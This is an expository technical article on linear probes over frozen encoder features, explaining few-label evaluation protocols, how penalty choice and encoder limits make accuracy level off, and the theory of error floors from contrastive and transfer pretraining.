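# Linear probes on frozen features: accuracy with few labels and why it levels off

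## What a linear probe on a frozen encoder is and how it is measured

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a pretrained neural network, called the encoder, whose weights stay fixed. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, a heartbeat recording or a passage of text, into a vector of numbers called features. These features are described as frozen because the encoder isn't updated on the new task, so the probe only has to learn how to weight them from labelled examples. The term goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which used such classifiers to measure how well each layer of a network separates the classes. Researchers now use linear probes to compare encoders, and practitioners use them to get a working classifier from a few labelled examples.

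The main alternative is fine-tuning, which updates the encoder's weights along with the classifier on the labelled task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image encoder CLIP, argues for evaluating encoders with a linear probe because fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn, while a linear classifier has too little flexibility to hide it. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) disagree in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*. On their 19 tasks with 1,000 labels each, one encoder averaged 57.3% with a linear classifier and 65.6% with fine-tuning, and the ranking of some encoders depended on the method. The two positions are compatible if the probe is taken to measure only how much class information a linear classifier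 can extract from the frozen features.

Many of these encoders learned without human-made class labels, in one of four ways:

- Contrastive pretraining shows the network two altered copies of one input, say two crops of a photograph, and trains it to give them similar features while pushing other inputs' features away.
- In self-distillation a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on a different view of the same image. The teacher is usually a slow-moving average of the student's own weights. The DINO family of image encoders works this way.
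- Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in.
- Image-text matching, CLIP's method, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture's features land near those of its own caption and far from those of other captions.

Some of these recipes need extra parts only during pretraining. *TransECG-SSL* (2026), which pretrains on heartbeats, discards its reconstruction decoder and contrastive head before probing and keeps a vector of 128 numbers per heartbeat.

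### The probe's objective

Let $f$ be the encoder, $x_i$ the $i$-th of $n$ labelled inputs, $z_i = f(x_i)$ its vector of $d$ features and $y_i$ its label, one of $M$ classes. L2-regularised logistic regression, the usual choice of probe, solves

$$\min_{W,\,b}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid z_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert W\rVert^2, \qquad p(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(w_j^\top z + b_j)}.$$

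Each class $c$ has a weight vector $w_c$ (a row of the matrix $W$) and an offset $b_c$. The fraction on the right, the softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities. The first term is small when the probe gives the correct classes high probability. The second term penalizes large weights, where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of all squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

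A linear probe can have many more parameters than training examples. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, it has about a million parameters, but one label per class gives it only 1,000 examples. Many different weight matrices then fit the training labels perfectly, and the regularization penalty determines which one training produces.

The encoder has to process each image only once. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, save the features to disk and train every classifier from the saved copy. They keep the best of nine combinations of learning rate and training length, with no explicit penalty. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) trains probes at 16 learning rates in parallel, following the practice of the DINOv2 encoder's developers. In protocols like these, taking a limited number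 of small steps keeps the probe's weights small, as a penalty with strength $\lambda$ would.

### Shots, draws and where the penalty comes from

In a $k$-shot test the experimenter draws $k$ labelled examples of each class at random. The CLIP paper uses 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. *Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Bär, Houlsby and colleagues, 2024) uses 1, 5, 10 and 25 on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Other ImageNet work reports the fraction of the training set used, where 1% is about 13 images per class and 100% about 1,280. Zhai and colleagues use 1,000 labels in total for every task, so the number of shots depends on the number of classes; it is ten on a 100-class dataset and 500 on a two-class one. *On the Effectiveness of Supervision in Asymmetric Non-Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses $N$-way $K$-shot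 episodes, which are small tasks with $N$ classes and $K$ examples of each.

With few labels, accuracy depends heavily on which examples are drawn. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a small DINOv2 encoder to EuroSAT satellite images with one label per class, and the 95% interval for accuracy ran from under 50% to over 80%. That experiment used fine-tuning; a probe's accuracy may vary less, but it also depends on which images are drawn. Averaging over repeated draws helps, as does giving every method the same draws. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a study of text features with 1 to 256 labelled documents per class, uses five draws for each number of labels per class and subtracts one method's accuracy from another's within each draw, which removes much of the variation caused by the draw.

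The penalty is harder to choose well. With enough labels, one can hold some out, try a range of values, and refit with the best. Zhai and colleagues split their 1,000 labels into 800 for training and 200 for validation, then retrain on all 1,000. With only four labels per class, few can be held out, and many experimenters tune on extra labels that a real user would not have. Bär and colleagues tune on 12,811 validation images even when the probe trains on 1,000.

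Tuning on a large validation set can inflate few-shot results, by an amount that depends on how many settings are tuned. *LAMP* (2026), a method that corrects a CLIP-style classifier with predictions from the encoder's intermediate layers, gained 5.3 and 6.7 points on EuroSAT at four shots with two encoders, but its validation split held 540 images per class. With one validation image per class, the search selected settings that did not use the intermediate layers in 19 of 20 runs. By contrast, *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has only two settings, the same for all datasets and shot counts, and choosing them on a restricted number of validation images per class changed no average by more than 0.3 points. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that for several more elaborate methods, the best values on one dataset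 did not work well on others.

Luo and colleagues doubt that the few labeled examples can also be used to choose settings such as the learning rate. Cross-validation (training on part of the labels, scoring on the rest and rotating) is impossible with only one labeled example per class, and with five folds it tunes for a training set a fifth smaller than the real one. They prefer to average the predictions from many settings. On one-shot EuroSAT tasks, single settings scored from 42% to 71%, and averaging predictions over learning rates scored 70%.

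In *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about a simpler problem. They tuned only the ratio in which a classifier mixes the features of a class's name with the mean features of its labelled images. Tuning it by leaving out one shot at a time came within 0.9 points of tuning it on the test set. CLAP and LP++, two linear probes that need no validation data, beat even the test-tuned mixture, by 1.9 and 1.5 points on average. A probe with a single $\lambda$ seems closer to this case than to fine-tuning, which has several sensitive settings, so with two or more shots the available labels are probably enough to avoid a bad $\lambda$.

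### The learning curve, and four ways it can go flat

A learning curve plots test accuracy or error against the label budget. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average,

$$\bar R_n = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\big[R(A(S_n))\big],$$

where $S_n$ is a random training set of size $n$, $A$ is the training procedure and $R$ is the resulting classifier's error on new data. (The plot of error against training steps often goes by the same name and is a different thing.) They advise a logarithmic axis for $n$, because a linear one can hide small gains, and fresh tuning at every $n$, because the best settings can depend strongly on it. Many measured curves fit the form $an^{-b}+c$, a power law that sinks towards a constant $c$, though not all do. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves, contains some that get worse with more data or bend the wrong way,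 and rescaling the features sometimes cures them.

When a probe's accuracy levels off, the encoder's features may be the limit. An encoder's error floor is the error that the best linear probe on its features would still make with unlimited labels. The rest of a probe's error is estimation error, which comes from fitting the probe to a finite number of labels, and only this part shrinks with more labels. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) names a plausible cause of a high floor in its title. If the features contain no information about a small lesion, labelling more X-rays will not help the probe detect it.

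A curve that looks flat may also still be improving, but too slowly to show over the label budgets plotted. The linear probe of Bär and colleagues scored 66.5%, 79.6%, 81.5% and 82.4% on ImageNet at 1, 5, 10 and 25 shots. On a linear axis, these scores appear to level off, but the gains per doubling of the labels were about 5.6, 1.9 and 0.7 points. Full ImageNet is between five and six further doublings away. If each added another 0.7 points, the probe would reach around 86%. If the gains kept shrinking as before, it would reach around 83%. Four budgets are too few to tell which would happen, and the easiest way to find out is to take one more measurement at a much larger budget.

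A third possibility is that the test set limits measured accuracy before the encoder does. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 95%. Luo and colleagues point out that StanfordCars, one of the 11 datasets in a standard few-shot benchmark, has many mislabelled images. Inputs that fit two classes have the same effect. One can often rule this out by finding a classifier that does clearly better on the same test images. In the ImageNet experiment of Bär and colleagues, the linear probe levelled off at 82.4%. A more flexible head on the same encoder trailed the probe at 10 shots but reached 83.2% at 25, so wrong test labels did not cause the probe's plateau.

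The last possibility is that the probe itself is badly fitted, and too strong a penalty is the instructive case because more labels do not repair it. Keep $\lambda$ fixed in the objective above and let $n$ grow. The average loss settles to its expected value $L(W)$, and the probe settles to the weights $W_\lambda$ that minimise $L(W)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$, not to the weights $W_0$ that minimise $L$. (This assumes that $W_0$ exists; if a linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, the unpenalised weights grow without limit.) The gradient of $L$ is zero at $W_0$ and $-\lambda W_\lambda$ at $W_\lambda$. Subtracting one from the other gives

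$$H\,(W_0 - W_\lambda) = \lambda W_\lambda,$$

with $H$ the curvature of the loss, averaged along the line between the two. There is no $n$ in this equation. Only a smaller $\lambda$ closes the gap, and *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the finite-sample version of the identity to prove that it does close as $\lambda$ goes to zero, provided there are more examples than features. *Towards a General Large Sample Theory for Regularized Estimators* (2017) makes the general point: with fixed tuning an estimator converges to its own regularised target, and to reach the true one in general the tuning has to change with $n$.

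Halving every weight and offset doesn't affect accuracy, because the top-scoring class stays the same. Accuracy suffers when weights shrink unevenly, which is easiest to see with squared loss instead of logistic loss. With squared loss and uncorrelated features, a feature with variance $s$ keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of its proper weight. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature with variance 1 keeps 91% and a feature with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. If both carry evidence about the class, the probe underweights the lower-variance feature tenfold relative to the other, whether it is trained on a thousand labels or a million.

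Whether a fixed penalty has this effect depends on whether the software divides it by the number of examples, $n$. scikit-learn's widely used *LogisticRegression* divides its penalty setting $\alpha$ this way, so $\lambda = \alpha/n$ and the bias fades as $n$ grows. (Older code sets $C = 1/\alpha$.) With $\alpha = 100$, $\lambda$ is 0.1 at 1,000 labels and 0.001 at 100,000, where the quiet feature has 91% of its weight back. Weight decay, the usual penalty in neural-network code, is not divided by $n$.

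Weight decay can also have almost no effect. *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026) trains its probe with a fixed weight decay of $10^{-4}$ and no validation split, but over 300 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, the decay shrinks the weights by only about 0.03%. Stopping after 300 steps regularizes the probe instead, and that number of steps is also fixed.

*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of brain recordings, checked whether unfinished fitting distorted its validation score, the area under the ROC curve, by refitting 120 selected probes to a much stricter tolerance. The score moved by less than 0.1 points each time, so unfinished fitting was not distorting it. But 45 of the 120 probes had selected the strongest or weakest penalty available, out of seven values of $C$ from $10^{-4}$ to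 100. The protocol did not widen the range, and a better penalty may lie outside it.

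## Why a fixed representation puts a floor under the error

An encoder can hold a probe back in two ways. It can lose information about the class, or it can keep the information in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. To tell these apart, compare the error rates of four classifiers, each more restricted than the one before:

- $R_X$ is the error of the best possible classifier that sees the raw input $x$.
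- $R_Z$ is the error of the best possible classifier, of any form, that sees only the features $z = f(x)$.
- $R_{\text{lin}}$ is the error of the best linear classifier on those features.
- $R_n$ is the average error of a probe trained on $n$ labels.

The probe's error is then a sum of four parts:

$$R_n = \underbrace{R_X}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{(R_Z - R_X)}_{\text{discarded by the encoder}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{lin}} - R_Z)}_{\text{kept, not linearly readable}} + \underbrace{(R_n - R_{\text{lin}})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

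None of the differences can be negative. A classifier on the features is also a classifier of the input that runs the encoder first, and a linear classifier is one of the possible classifiers on the features. Only the estimation error depends on the number of labels; the other three parts add up to the error floor, $R_{\text{lin}}$. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) uses a related split to compare real encoders, with the irreducible error set to zero and a separate part for the limited pretraining data.

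### Information that is missing and information a line cannot read

A classifier on frozen features computes $g(f(x))$ for some function $g$. If two images have the same features, $g$ gives both the same output, whatever $g$ is and however many labels it was trained on.

The best accuracy possible from the features is the average over $z$ of $\max_c P(c \mid z)$, the probability of the most likely class. Each $P(c \mid z)$ is itself an average of $P(c \mid x)$ over the inputs that share the features $z$. The maximum of an average never exceeds the average of the maxima, so the best accuracy from the features never exceeds the best accuracy from the input. The two are equal when inputs that share a feature vector also share a most likely class. An encoder can therefore discard the lighting in a photograph without lowering the best accuracy on a task that does not depend on lighting.

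If an encoder maps 20% of the images in each of two balanced classes to the same feature vector, a classifier must give all of those images the same label, which is right for half of them. Even if it classifies the other 80% perfectly, its accuracy cannot exceed 80% + 10% = 90%. The ceiling depends on how evenly the classes mix. If three quarters of that 20% came from one class, choosing that class would be right for 15% of all images, and the ceiling would be 95%.

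The other kind of loss occurs when the features keep the information needed to predict the label, but a linear probe can't fully use it. Suppose there are four tight clusters of equal size at the corners of a square, with positive labels at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and negative labels at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. In this XOR pattern, the label depends on whether the two coordinates agree, so a classifier that multiplies them is always right. No linear score $w^\top z + b$ can match it. If the score were positive on both positive clusters, adding the two scores would cancel $w$ and leave $2b > 0$. Negative scores on both negative clusters would likewise give $2b < 0$, which is a contradiction. A linear probe therefore gets at least one cluster wrong. Calling a point positive when $z_1 + z_2 > 1$ misclassifies only the cluster at $(-1,-1)$, for 75% accuracy.

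Logistic regression would not find that line, because it minimises log loss rather than the number of mistakes, and on four symmetric clusters the log loss is lowest when every weight is zero. With unlimited labels, the probe therefore converges to giving both classes equal probability. Real features are rarely this symmetric, but where classes overlap, a fitted probe's error can still converge to a value somewhat above $R_{\text{lin}}$, so the estimation error does not always fall to zero.

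The two kinds of loss call for different tests. A more flexible classifier on the same features, such as a small neural network, can recover information that a linear probe cannot use. Identifying what the encoder discarded requires a comparison with a model that sees the input, because no classifier on the features can reveal it. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice. A deep network rarely gives two different images exactly the same features, but it may separate them by so little that no realistic number of labels would let a probe use the difference.

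### Why the encoder with the higher floor can win

An encoder affects the estimation error as well as the floor, and for squared error we can calculate both exactly. Suppose the label is a number $y = w^\top z + \varepsilon$, where the $d$ features $z$ are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is independent of them with variance $s^2$. Then $s^2$ is the error floor, because no linear function of the features can predict $\varepsilon$.

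Stack the $n$ labelled feature vectors in a matrix $Z$. Least squares misses the true weights by $\hat w - w = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top \varepsilon$. On a new example this adds, on average, $s^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[(Z^\top Z)^{-1}]\big)$ to the squared error. For Gaussian features $\mathbb{E}[(Z^\top Z)^{-1}] = \Sigma^{-1}/(n-d-1)$, the covariance cancels, and the trace of what is left is $d/(n-d-1)$. So

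$$\text{test error} = s^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right), \qquad n > d+1.$$

*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) credits Breiman and Freedman with the old result that gives the risk in the Gaussian model when there are no more features than examples.

Encoder A has 50 features and a floor of $s^2 = 0.20$, while encoder B has 500 features and a floor of 0.10.

| Labels | Error with A | Error with B |
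| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 0.218 | 0.605 |
| 951 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 2,000 | 0.205 | 0.133 |
| 10,000 | 0.201 | 0.105 |

At 600 labels A looks far better, and its curve is already almost flat. Over the next 9,400 labels its error falls by only 0.017. B's floor is half as high, but its probe has ten times as many weights to estimate, and at 600 labels the cost of estimating them swamps the gain. They tie at 951 labels. In general the crossover point is

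$$n = 1 + \frac{s_A^2\, d_B - s_B^2\, d_A}{s_A^2 - s_B^2},$$

so it moves out as B gains features and as the two floors get closer. To come within 10% of its own floor an encoder needs $11d + 1$ labels, which is 551 for A and 5,501 for B.

In the formula, $s^2$ multiplies the whole bracket, so an encoder that discards information raises both the floor and the estimation error. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *Optimal Representation Size*, using a model of the full pipeline. Their pretraining step keeps the main directions of variation in unlabelled data, and they then fit a linear regression on those directions using a separate labelled set. When the inputs of the labelled task vary equally in all directions and the labels outnumber the kept directions, their result reduces to $s^2(1 + d/(n-d))$, the large-sample version of the formula above. Here $s^2$ is the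 label noise plus the part of the signal in the discarded directions, which acts as extra noise in the regression. If the inputs vary more in one direction than in the others, discarded and kept directions can become correlated, and part of the lost signal then biases the fitted weights. The size of the representation is a trade-off in their model, because keeping more directions can reduce the lost signal but increases $d/(n-d)$.

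According to *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019), Gaussian features come close to minimising the minimax risk in high dimension, where minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error any method can guarantee. Features with another distribution are therefore unlikely to need many fewer labels than the formula gives under its Gaussian assumption.

However, plain least squares makes B's error higher than it needs to be. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) shows that the error of least squares peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples, and B is near that peak with 500 features and 600 labels. A penalty on the weights would help B much more than A there, so the two would probably tie at fewer than 951 labels. The formula describes squared error, and accuracy follows the same pattern with different numbers.

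### What contrastive pretraining guarantees

None of this explains why an encoder trained without labels should have a low floor in the first place. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, derived a guarantee from the pretraining loss. They assume that the data come from hidden, or latent, classes such as dogs and trees. A similar pair $x, x^+$ is two independent draws from one latent class. A negative example $x^-$ comes from a latent class picked at random. The labelled task then asks the probe to tell some of these same latent classes apart. Pretraining minimises

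$$L_{\text{un}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x)^\top (f(x^+) - f(x^-))\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a hinge or logistic loss, small when the features of $x$ line up better with those of $x^+$ than with those of $x^-$.

The proof replaces $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ by the mean features of their classes. Because $\ell$ is convex, averaging inside it can only lower the loss. What remains is the loss of a linear classifier that uses the class means as its weights. Sometimes the negative example happens to come from the same class as the pair. Call the probability of this $\tau$; with 100 equally common classes it is 1%. The two means then cancel and the loss is exactly 1. Subtracting these cases leaves, for the average two-class task,

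$$L_{\text{sup}}(f) \le \frac{L_{\text{un}}(f) - \tau}{1-\tau},$$

where $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the loss of the best linear classifier on the features. Since $\ell$ is at least 1 on every mistake, $L_{\text{sup}}$ is also an upper limit on the error rate. Pretraining on a finite number of pairs adds a term that shrinks as the pairs increase. The number of labels does not appear anywhere, because the whole inequality is about the floor.

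The guarantee is useful only if pretraining can bring $L_{\text{un}}$ close to $\tau$, and collisions, where $x$ and $x^-$ share a class, make this harder. If all three examples are dogs, the encoder can still lower the loss by pushing one of them away. Arora and colleagues therefore give a second version of the bound, with two terms that more labels cannot reduce. One is the contrastive loss over cases where the negative is from another class. The other measures how widely the features spread within a class, with a weight that grows with $\tau$. Using more negatives per pair also raises that weight, and in their experiments extra negatives stopped helping after a point.

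Contrastive pretraining can also create an error floor even when the network is capable of better features. Arora and colleagues constructed two small cases in which the encoder can take one of two forms. One form lets a line separate the classes perfectly, and the other maps every input to zero. In both cases, the contrastive loss is lower for the encoder that maps everything to zero. The loss uses inner products, which count every direction in feature space, including those a linear classifier would learn to ignore. A large irrelevant component or a wide spread within a class therefore makes the good encoder's loss very high.

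Their experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, is a fair test of the theory because they met its assumption by drawing each similar pair from the same labelled class. With a trained linear layer, the contrastive encoder reached 93.2% on the average two-class task. On all 100 classes at once, which the theory does not cover, it reached 36.9%. The same architecture trained with labels got 69.9%, even with a simple classifier built from class means. So a good guarantee for pairs of classes can coexist with a poor result on the full problem. In the same setting, the contrastive encoder beat a network trained from scratch by almost 4 points on the 100-way task when both used a tenth of the labels. That comparison somewhat favors the contrastive encoder, since they had already used the class labels to choose the pairs.

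In practice nobody has such pairs. Usually $x$ and $x^+$ are two crops of one photograph, which share much more than a class. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, object that such crops are independent only given the original photograph, and that the photograph is too complex a hidden variable for the earlier theorems to mean much. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the latent-class assumption by making the classes finer, for example one particular type of car. That makes independence more believable, but if the later task is to recognise cars in general, its classes are no longer the latent ones, and the bound of Arora and colleagues does not directly apply.

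HaoChen and colleagues replace independence with a graph. Its points are all the altered images that the pretraining could ever produce, and the weight of the edge between two of them is the probability that one random photograph gives rise to both. Two very different bulldogs may never share a crop, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. Two numbers describe the graph:

- $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the error of the best classifier that sees only one altered image. It is small when edges between classes are rare.
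- $\rho$ measures how well connected the graph is inside its clusters. However one divides the graph into about $d/2$ groups, at least one group has a share $\rho$ or more of its edge weight leading out of it.

They also change the loss slightly, to

$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

The encoder that minimises the loss recovers the leading $d$ eigenvectors of the graph's normalised edge matrix, up to changes that don't affect a linear probe. These eigenvectors are the patterns that vary most smoothly along the edges.

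The proof is easiest to follow with two classes and $N$ equally likely altered images, whose labels form a vector $g$ of zeros and ones. Two alterations of one photograph rarely have different labels, so $g$ changes little along edges, and its total variation over the graph is at most $N\alpha$. The vector $g$ is the sum of a part that the $d$ eigenvectors can express and a remainder. The remainder varies along edges at a rate of at least $\lambda_{d+1}$, the next eigenvalue, so its squared length is at most $N\alpha/\lambda_{d+1}$. By a standard inequality from graph theory, $\lambda_{d+1}$ is at least roughly $\rho^2$. Some linear function of the features therefore matches the labels with a mean squared error of about $\alpha/\rho^2$.

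With finite data, and leaving out constants and a smaller term, the bound on the probe's error becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}\log d \;+\; \epsilon_{\text{pre}} \;+\; M\,C\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ falls with the number of unlabelled images, $M$ is the number of classes, and $C$ limits the size of the probe's weights. More labels shrink only the term containing $n$. HaoChen and colleagues call $\alpha/\rho^2$ unavoidable even with infinite labelled and unlabelled data.

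The bound always includes a floor, but this is only an upper limit on the probe's actual floor, and a particular encoder may do much better. The limit also becomes uninformative even at small values of $\alpha$. With $\rho = 0.1$, an $\alpha$ of 0.001 gives a ratio of 0.1, but an $\alpha$ of 0.01 gives 1, which rules out nothing. HaoChen and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to be tiny, because cropping or adding noise will almost never turn a husky and a Birman cat into the same picture. That seems right for many tasks, but it fails when the alterations remove what the label depends on. If pretraining distorts colours and two bird species differ only in colour, the graph joins them, $\alpha$ is large, and the loss does not train the encoder to separate them. Crops that leave out a small lesion have the same effect. The theorem allows a label to cover several clusters, such as breeds of dog, but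 it does not help when a label divides a single cluster.

A low contrastive loss does not by itself determine how the features are arranged. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) argues that the theory has to take the network's architecture into account, though its own transfer bounds do so only for linear representations. *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which the features minimise the contrastive loss but, for some labelling of the data, a linear predictor has no non-trivial guarantee. Linear probes on real contrastive encoders do much better than that, so something about the networks or their training must favour useful arrangements, and these theorems leave most of this effect unexplained.

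### Representations learned from other labelled tasks

Other encoders learn from labels, but on other tasks. The theory for them is cleaner, and it separates the effect of pretraining data from the effect of labels on the new task. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider $T$ source tasks with $n_s$ labels each. They fit one shared representation and a separate linear predictor per task, then freeze the representation and train a new predictor on $n$ labels from the target task. For a linear map from $D$ inputs to $d$ features, the error beyond the label noise is at most of the order

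$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dD}{n_s T} + \frac{d}{n}\right),$$

ignoring logarithms and a constant for how well the source inputs cover the target's. Learning the target task from scratch gives $\sigma^2 D/n$.

As an invented example, let $\sigma^2 = 1$, with 1,000 inputs, 10 features and 100 source tasks of 10,000 labels each. The source term is 0.01. With 1,000 target labels, the target term is also 0.01, for a total error of 0.02. Learning from scratch would need 50,000 labels to match that. With 10,000 target labels, the total is 0.011, nearly all of it from the source term, which more target labels cannot reduce. The curve levels off because the encoder had too little pretraining data, and more source data would lower the floor.

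That last remedy relies on strong assumptions. Du and colleagues assume that a perfect shared representation exists, with every task exactly linear in it apart from noise. They also assume that the source inputs vary in every direction that the target inputs do, and that the source tasks together use every direction of the feature space. If one assumes only that the tasks are drawn at random from a common pool, then in some cases the error with $T$ source tasks stays on the order of $1/T$ however many labels each task has.

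*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extends the analysis to general losses and non-linear representations. Its error bound has one term for the difference between the learned representation and the true one, which stays constant as target labels increase, and another that typically falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The paper defines the diversity of the source tasks by how tightly a small average error on those tasks limits the error on the worst new task. If no source task uses some component of the true representation, training cannot distinguish the right version of that component from a wrong one, and a new task that depends on it gets no benefit from transfer. For example, an encoder that learned only to sort objects by shape may have no usable features for their texture.

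Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution. This is reasonable when each task is to recognize a different class of ImageNet photograph, but false when an ImageNet encoder is applied to X-rays. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, consider a perfect shared representation unrealistic for this kind of transfer. They assume instead that each task has its own ideal representation, close to a common one, and construct a case where ignoring the differences substantially increases the error.

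In their example, a few input directions have variance 1 and all the others have a small variance. Each task's labels combine a pattern in the low-variance directions, which all tasks share, with a task-specific adjustment in the high-variance directions. The adjustments account for more of the variation in the labels, so a method that fits one fixed representation to all the source tasks learns the high-variance directions and misses the shared pattern, even with infinitely many tasks and unlimited data for each. Any method that uses this representation for a new task does no better in the worst case than learning from scratch, with an error of order $\sigma^2 D/n$, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions and $n$ is the number of labels for the new task. If the source training lets each task adjust the representation slightly, it finds the shared pattern, and the error is at most of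 order $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, with $\sigma = 1$ and $D = n = 10{,}000$, the error is 1 with the fixed representation and 0.01 with the adjustable one. The fixed representation would need a million labels to reach 0.01.

Here, "frozen" describes how the encoder learned from the source tasks. The lower bound holds even for methods that fine-tune the encoder afterwards, so it doesn't prove that fine-tuning beats probing. The problem is pretraining that never prepared the encoder for adaptation. A plain linear probe on the same representation does even worse. The shared pattern contributes a variance of 1/2 to the labels, and the task's own adjustment contributes 1. Because the shared pattern is independent of every feature the encoder kept, the probe loses a third of the signal variance, and its error stays at least 1/2 above the label noise however many labels it has.

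## How dimension and spectrum set the number of labels needed

Two encoders with the same number of features and the same error floor can need very different numbers of labels. One encoder's features may vary mostly along a few directions and the other's along hundreds, and the task may depend on the directions that vary most or on ones that barely vary. These differences determine how fast error falls as labels are added when the probe has a penalty or fewer labels than features, as most few-label probes do. They don't affect plain least squares when labels outnumber features, because its estimation error then depends only on the error floor, the number of features and the number of labels.

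When the features $z$ are shifted to have mean zero, their covariance matrix is $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$. Its eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are perpendicular directions in feature space. Its eigenvalues $\mu_1 \ge \dots \ge \mu_d$ are called the spectrum, where $\mu_i$ is the variance of the features along $v_i$. If $w$ holds the weights of the best linear predictor, direction $v_i$ accounts for $\mu_i (w^\top v_i)^2$ of the variance in the labels. A task is well aligned with the features when the directions with the largest eigenvalues account for most of that variance.

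Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, use a formula that several groups had derived for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights. With the floor $s^2$ written as a separate term, it reads

$$\text{test error} \approx \frac{s^2 + \sum_i \mu_i (w^\top v_i)^2 \left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\mu_i}\right)^2}{1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\kappa}\right)^2}, \qquad \frac{\lambda}{\kappa} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\kappa} = 1.$$

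The second equation determines $\kappa$, which acts as a threshold on variance. Directions with $\mu_i$ far above $\kappa$ add almost nothing to the sum in the numerator, because the probe has learned their weights, while directions with $\mu_i$ far below $\kappa$ add all of their signal, as if the probe gave them zero weight. More labels lower $\kappa$. With no penalty and fewer labels than features, the second equation becomes $\sum_i \mu_i/(\mu_i+\kappa) = n$, so $n$ labels are enough to learn roughly $n$ directions, starting with those of highest variance.

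If a handful of leading directions carry nearly all the signal, a few dozen labels bring $\kappa$ below the eigenvalues of those directions, and the error curve flattens. If the signal is spread over thousands of low-variance directions, each doubling of the labels lets the probe learn a little more of it, so the error keeps falling slowly.

### The error peak near n = d

The denominator in the formula accounts for noise in the fitted weights, and without a penalty it can come close to zero. Take encoder B again, with its 500 features and floor of 0.10, and suppose that the features all have equal variance and that the signal contributes a variance of 1 to the labels. Above 500 labels, the large-sample error of least squares is $s^2\big(1 + \frac{d}{n-d}\big)$. Below 500, many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. If the probe takes the smallest of them, the error is

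$$\Big(1 - \frac{n}{d}\Big) + s^2\Big(1 + \frac{n}{d-n}\Big).$$

The first bracket is signal that the labels cannot yet determine, and it shrinks steadily. The second grows without limit as $n$ approaches $d$.

| Labels | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 250 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 490 | 5.02 | 0.38 |
| 600 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
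| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

At 490 labels, the unpenalised probe does far worse than predicting the average label for every input, which would give an error of 1.10. The probe has almost exactly as many weights as labels, just enough to fit the noise in every label. The sampled features also happen to vary very little along some direction, so fitting small label errors requires enormous weights along it. Label noise adds an error proportional to $1/b$ to the squared weights along a direction with sample variance $b$.

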